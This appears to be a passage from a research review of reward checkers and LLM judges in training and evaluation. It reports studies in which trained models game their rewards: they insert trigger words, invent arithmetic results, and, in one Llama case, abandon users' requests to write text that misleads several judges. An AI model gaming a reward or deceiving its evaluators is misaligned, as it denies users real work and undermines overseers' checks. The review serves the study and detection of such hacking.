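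Other experiments also suggest that tolerance for bad rewards depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all the references were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new questions. Some of the supposedly wrong references may have been right. Gupta and Joshi mention a similar experiment in which 16.4% of such labels were correct.

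Qwen's results may also overstate what it learned. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the gains from noisy or even random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to Llama or OLMo. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had probably seen the benchmark, so training may have helped it recall answers more than solve problems. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help Qwen, but a 40% error rate is not safe for models in general.

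### Errors that the model can learn to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect checker to compare random errors with systematic ones. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers, where the true answer is always known. The table shows how often the models solved new sums on a single attempt.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
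|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing word A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing word B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

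Both were ordinary words that the models already used. The model rewarded for word A added the word and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly. Soon nearly every answer earned the full reward, so there was nothing left to learn from and accuracy stopped improving. Word B accompanied a habit of making up a result instead of working out the sum, so rewarding the word taught the model the habit, and it lost the ability it had started with.

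The theory for random errors cannot explain this collapse. The checker that rewards word B also accepts every right answer, so its $J$ cannot be negative, and the theory predicts no progress at worst. But the checker gives 1 to every answer that contains the word and to other answers only if they are right, which at first is about a fifth of the time, so the model can gain far more by using the word than by getting better at arithmetic.

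To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a pattern, which they call its conditional advantage. It is negative if those outputs tend to be worse than the model's other answers. They trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted anything containing a particular three-word phrase. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, common ones led to collapse and rare ones usually faded away. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage mostly led to a plateau. Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but the first appeared in 12.8% of the model's initial outputs and the second in 5.9%. The true reward ended at 0.02 with the first and 0.89 with the second.

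A checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how much it will harm the models trained with it. One test compared two checkers that accepted wrong answers close to the right one. The first accepted them only if they erred in a particular direction, while the second allowed errors in either direction. The first checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but trained worse models.

Systematic false rejections did much less harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

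Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to get the models off most plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Egashira and colleagues found the same patterns with a 32-billion-parameter model, but only on arithmetic and with errors they had planted. Most of these errors also worked every time. When word B led to a false acceptance only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it.

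Errors in real tests can be less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used unit tests that were already too weak. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. They also report that false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. Language-model judges may be easier to exploit. In another study they review, 5 of 10 mathematics training runs with a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into outputs with no solution.

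### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges as rewards

For tasks without a checkable answer, researchers cannot compare a judge with a perfect checker. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from March 2026, used a stronger judge instead. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, which they call the gold-standard judge, scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9.
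2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. Reasoning judges first learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then practised with a reward for scores close to its own.
3. Each judge supplied the reward for training three other models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps.
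4. Both the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored the trained models on 1,000 new requests.

Nearly all the trained models eventually received close to the highest score from the judge that trained them, while the gold-standard judge's scores for models trained by non-reasoning judges rose at first and then fell substantially. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

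Models trained by the reasoning judges kept scoring higher with the gold-standard judge. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, so Liu and colleagues read the outputs to see what had changed. The Llama model no longer did what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about what the request allowed and how good the reply was. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. It still misled the gold-standard judge after several changes to the judge's prompt, including some aimed at this exact pattern.

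The outputs also misled a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly below o3 (92.4%). It scored much lower, 39.1%, on the benchmark's hard prompts. A Llama model trained with a pairwise reasoning judge learned similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

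How closely a judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on fixed outputs did not predict the result. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low by the end |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Low by the end |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained without the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 0.85 | Low by the end |
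| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on that reasoning | 0.86 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on that reasoning | 0.89 | High |

The last two judges probably learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so outputs that misled them misled it too. More reasoning did help by the study's own measure. Judges trained to use about 43 tokens per verdict led to more exploitation than those using about 200, and neither did as well as the judges using about 980. But no people graded the outputs, so the high scores do not show that reasoning judges trained more useful models, and for the Llama model, the outputs are strong evidence that they did not.

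### Keeping the judge's scores within a checker's limits

Where a checker is available, it can limit how much reward a model gains by misleading the judge. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this with a method called HERO. A checker first sorts the answers to a mathematics question into accepted and rejected. A reward model, here a model that outputs only a numerical score, then ranks the answers within each group. If $s$ is an answer's score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its group, the reward is

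$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the checker rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the checker accepts it} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the checker accepts two answers and rejects two others, and the reward model scores the accepted answers 8 and 6 and the rejected ones 7 and 1. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.05, the accepted answers get rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, and the rejected ones get 0.05 and −0.05. The rejected answer that scored 7 gets a much lower reward than the accepted answer that scored 6. If the checker rejects all four answers, the model being trained can still learn from the differences in the reward model's scores. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which those scores vary widely.

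Tao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on 2,000 questions that a checker can easily grade and another on 2,000 that it often cannot. They tested both copies on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two without. The table gives average accuracy. Before this training, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 47.1% on the others.

| Reward | Easy-to-check training: easy tests | Easy-to-check training: hard tests | Hard-to-check training: easy tests | Hard-to-check training: hard tests |
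|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Checker only | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO came first in every column, but its largest lead shrinks from 9 points to about 4 against a fairer baseline, which uses Qwen2.5-7B to compare answers with the reference. That baseline scored 62.5% on the hard tests after training on easy-to-check problems. Gains were smaller on OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model. The limits seem to matter, since averaging the checker's verdict and the reward model's score gave at most 61.4% on one of the hard tests, compared with 73.2% for HERO.

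The limits are meant to prevent the kind of collapse that occurred when training used the reward model alone. On hard-to-check questions, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to almost zero. The table above does not show this collapse, presumably because its figures come from an earlier point in training.

HERO also inherits the checker's mistakes, since a right answer that the checker rejects never gets a higher reward than a wrong one it accepts. When the checker rejects every answer to a question, the reward model alone determines which ones are reinforced. If training divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, even rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 produce a full-sized signal. Tao and colleagues tested HERO only on mathematics. GPT-4o graded the hard tests for Qwen3-4B, so part of HERO's advantage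 depends on another judge's verdicts.

### Rubrics as rewards

Where no checker is available, a rubric can at least replace one overall score with separate criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well this resists exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) as the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

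Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer never stated, or treated a mention of the right topic as enough.

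The stronger judge did not make up for incomplete rubrics. The panel of three models preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for accuracy and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

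A likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving out something undesirable. The model could therefore score higher by saying more, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by retraining with rebalanced rubrics. They also had no human ratings of the trained models' answers, and they ran each set-up only once.

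Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric judge. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a harmless-looking feature, such as a certain tone or format. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight set-ups (four biases on each of two datasets). The model learned to exploit the bonus in six, starting between steps 68 and 478. It exploited a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training on quality also made the feature more common. In the other two set-ups, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover.

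The three models that exploited a planted bias in the reward became worse at following instructions. They scored between 23.7 and 27.3 on the benchmark IFBench, compared with 31.7 for the untrained model and 33.3 for the model trained without a planted bias. On HealthBench, only one of the three fell below its starting score, but none did as well as the model trained without a planted bias.

### Separate judges for training and measurement

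In all these experiments, the training judge's scores showed little or no sign of the problem. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, the training reward was highest at or near the end of training, but the panel's scores had peaked much earlier. A developer who chose the version with the highest training reward would have picked a worse model.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple way to check whether a model is learning to exploit the judge used in training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to questions unlike those used in training. If one judge is always stricter by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a growing gap suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge.

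A separate judge still won't detect the exploitation of a weakness it shares with the training judge. One of Wang and colleagues' exploiting models lost 8 points on IFBench, but on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers, it scored 10.5, close to the untrained model's 10.3. The Llama model trained by Liu and colleagues misled its training judge, the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they read its outputs. Developers should therefore also measure the trained model with a checker where one exists, and have people read a sample of its outputs.

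## Reports from teams that run judges

In the training experiments, researchers could plant an error in the judge and then train again without it. Teams that run judges for a product or a benchmark can rarely do this. Their reports cover real costs, changing models and real decisions, but they usually have small samples, often use the authors' own labels, and seldom include a control group.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

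MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners, writing feedback and chatbots for pupils. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the 21 judges that monitor the output of these tools. Each judge checks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a reply that mishandles a pupil's distress. The judges review output after the fact, and their flags help analysts decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system alerts teachers in real time.

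As the product improved, most flags became false alarms. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of evaluations and failed to confirm 94% of them. In one incident, a provider upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the share of replies that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before it could rule out a real decline. In the controlled comparisons described earlier, upgrading a judge often made no measurable difference to its accuracy, but those comparisons used pairs of answers, so they are little help in measuring how often a judge raises an alarm.

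Scores can also change without a known upgrade. In *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals*, Siegel (2025) reports that results of identical tests at the data company Scale AI differed by as much as 15% from one day to the next.

### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

Suppose one reply in 10,000 is a real failure. A judge catches every failure and wrongly flags only 1% of good replies, so its Youden index is 0.99. These are its verdicts on a million replies:

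| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real failures | 100 | 0 |
| 999,900 good replies | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 100 of the 10,099 flags are real, or just under 1%. If $\pi$ is the share of replies that are failures, $c$ the share of failures the judge catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

This share is the precision of the flags. The judge in the example already catches every bad reply, so only a lower false-alarm rate can raise its precision. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one good reply in 10,000.

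### The three changes

MagicSchool first changed how many failing verdicts it takes to flag a reply. Most of its judges now run up to three, four or five times on the same reply, which goes to the main queue only if it fails every run. The judge stops at the first passing verdict, so most replies still need only about one call. If a reply fails an early run and passes a later one, the system records the case at a lower priority.

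The team also chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs 12 of them, mostly those for tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 runs eight, including those for mathematics and truncated replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 runs one.

Finally, the team softened most of the rubrics. Depending on the judge, a failure now has to be unmistakable, dominate the reply, or show in the reply as a whole rather than in one checklist item. The old rubric for excessive praise failed any reply with three praising phrases close together, even if it also gave specific corrections. The new one fails a reply only if it has at least five and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

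Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the changes separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. Five judges still run only once, and one of them, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11.3% of test replies to none. Repetition helped less. In an early trial with three of the most critical judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%, probably because repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors were independent, three runs would reduce a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million.

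Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging across different models consistently beat running one model several times. MagicSchool considered mixed panels but decided the likely gain did not justify the extra work of managing them.

### What happened to the flags

The team measured the effect using 2,482 invented requests designed to be risky, with ordinary replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also wrote or generated 570 severe failures, 12 to 79 for each judge.

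| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 replies | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision of the flags | 0.6% | 49% |
| Severe failures caught by the weakest judge | 73% | 100% |

False flags fell by 99%. The rise from 24 to 43 real failures is less certain, because people checked all 88 later flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier ones.

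Two judges that look for truncated and malformed replies account for much of the precision. All 30 of their flags were real, and a simple program might have caught many of these failures. The other 19 judges raised 58 flags, of which 13 (22%) were real. The paper is inconsistent about 20 of those 58 flags, which concern incomplete replies. They are described as false in the main text and as real in a table caption, but only the main text fits the total of 43 real flags.

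Softer rubrics also change what counts as a failure. With a softer rubric, the judge for shallow replies flagged 0.1% of the test set, down from 55%, although the replies were the same. The new rate is useful to an analyst looking for urgent problems, but it is not evidence that the unflagged replies have much depth.

Precision in real use may be well below 49%, because the team chose its settings on the same 2,482 replies it used to report the results, and failures are probably more common among those replies than in ordinary use. The 45 false alarms came from about 52,000 verdicts, a rate of 0.09%. At that rate, if each kind of failure occurred once in 10,000 replies, only about 10% of flags would be real. Ordinary replies may cause fewer false alarms than risky ones, which would raise that percentage.

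### Severe failures and subtle ones

Catching all 570 severe failures is a useful minimum requirement, but it is little evidence of how well a judge catches subtle ones. The team kept a case only if people and several language models agreed that it was a clear failure, which made a high catch rate likely. Some sets were also small, and a judge that caught all 12 cases in its set could still miss about a quarter of similar ones.

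The unanimity rule affects subtle failures much more than severe ones. If the runs are independent and each flags 99% of severe failures and 60% of subtle ones, all five will flag 95% of the severe failures but only 8% of the subtle ones. Some subtle cases will reach the lower-priority list, but a reply that passes the first run leaves no sign of disagreement. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be wrong for a system that protects users in real time.

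The changes did not work for five other judges, which check whether a reply follows all the instructions in a conversation. Their best versions still flagged between 2% and 21% of the test replies. The team now thinks a separate judge for each important instruction would work better.

Other teams have the opposite problem, with judges that accept too much. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, recommends rejecting an output if at least 4 of 14 judges object. This rule reduced the largest error from 14.8% under majority voting to 2.8% and handled missing verdicts better. A correction based on five sets of human labels reduced the largest error further, to 1.2%, but the labels took about 200 hours. A developer therefore needs to know whether its judges accept or reject too much before choosing a voting rule.

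### Google's advice on auditing judges

Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes it, the guidance has three parts:

1. Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much the score varies. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa.
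3. Use several judges. Give each criterion its own judge, so that good formatting cannot raise the score for accuracy, and have at least two different models assess the same output.

A judge that makes the same mistake every time will pass the first check. The second check works badly for rare failures. If one reply in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no bad replies. A team like MagicSchool's has to label the replies its judge flags to measure precision, and find another way to look for missed failures.

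Using a separate judge for each criterion can also make verdicts stricter. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges are usually more lenient about a rule when they check it as part of a larger set. For example, when Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only the rule on regulated advice, it objected to a reply that encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin. It found no violation in the same reply when it checked OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains that rule. A team that splits one judge into many may therefore get more flags, and should measure false alarms again.

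Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. But agreement is weak protection against shared mistakes, since Kohli found that nine judges amounted to only about two independent votes.

*Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, gives more specific steps. Experts first write a rubric, then label 30 to 50 outputs as pass or fail and explain each label. If their agreement (kappa) is below 0.61, they revise the rubric before anyone tests the judge. The developer then measures what share of the judge's flags are correct and what share of failures it catches, and sets a target for each based on whether false alarms or missed failures are worse. For toxic text, the target is to catch every failure, even if that means more false alarms. The guide recommends repeating the process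 whenever developers change the model behind the judge.

The guide ends with a test on 15 to 20 new outputs. This is enough to reveal a very inaccurate judge, but not to estimate how many failures the judge misses, because if a tenth of outputs are bad, a sample of 20 will contain about two bad ones. The fixed kappa threshold can also be too strict when failures are rare.

### How benchmark builders check their judges

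People who build benchmarks or run experiments often report how they validated their judges in a paragraph or an appendix. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra et al., 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade answers to financial questions by compressed language models. Claude Sonnet 5 regraded 3,000 of the answers and gave the same verdict on 91.6%. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements without seeing the judges' verdicts. After weighting each group by its share of the 3,000 answers, DeepSeek matched the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%.

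The two judges were almost equally accurate, but DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the researcher accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the researcher rejected. When Claude graded everything, scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every statistically significant difference between the methods of preparing the compressed models remained significant and kept its direction. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the judges support the same conclusions. A change in strictness largely cancels out in a comparison if it affects both sides alike. However, some of the damage from compression exceeded 40 points, and smaller differences might not survive a change of judge.

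In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) used judges to build a benchmark in which agents search documents for evidence that helps with a forecast. A model wrote the documents, and judges checked each step. The researchers labelled some examples for every step and revised the judges' prompts until the judges were at least as strict as the researchers. Strictness makes sense here because a wrongly accepted draft stays in the benchmark, while a wrongly rejected one only has to be rewritten.

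But repeating a step until the judge accepts the result can still let errors through. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones. If half of all drafts are bad, about 5% of the accepted drafts will be bad. If nine in ten are bad, as might happen on a hard task, a third of the accepted drafts will be bad. In addition to using these judges, Tang and colleagues tested whether a reader could reconstruct the evidence from the documents, and had experts repair the faults that a final audit found.

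*D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the outputs of scientific programs were complete and plausible enough to use in training tasks. One researcher labelled 52 of these outputs. The judge accepted 27 of the 31 good ones and none of the 21 bad ones. For building a dataset, rejecting a few good outputs is better than accepting bad ones. But with only 21 bad outputs in the sample, the judge's true rate of accepting them could still be as high as 16%.

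The same project also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write checkers for the tasks and compared them with human-written checkers on 424 solutions. The two sets agreed 87.5% of the time. A simpler method that rejected every solution agreed with the human-written checkers 86.1% of the time, because they accepted only about 14% of the solutions. Claude's checkers accepted 66% of the solutions that the human-written checkers accepted and rejected 91% of those they rejected. These rates imply that nearly half of the solutions Claude's checkers accepted failed the human-written ones.
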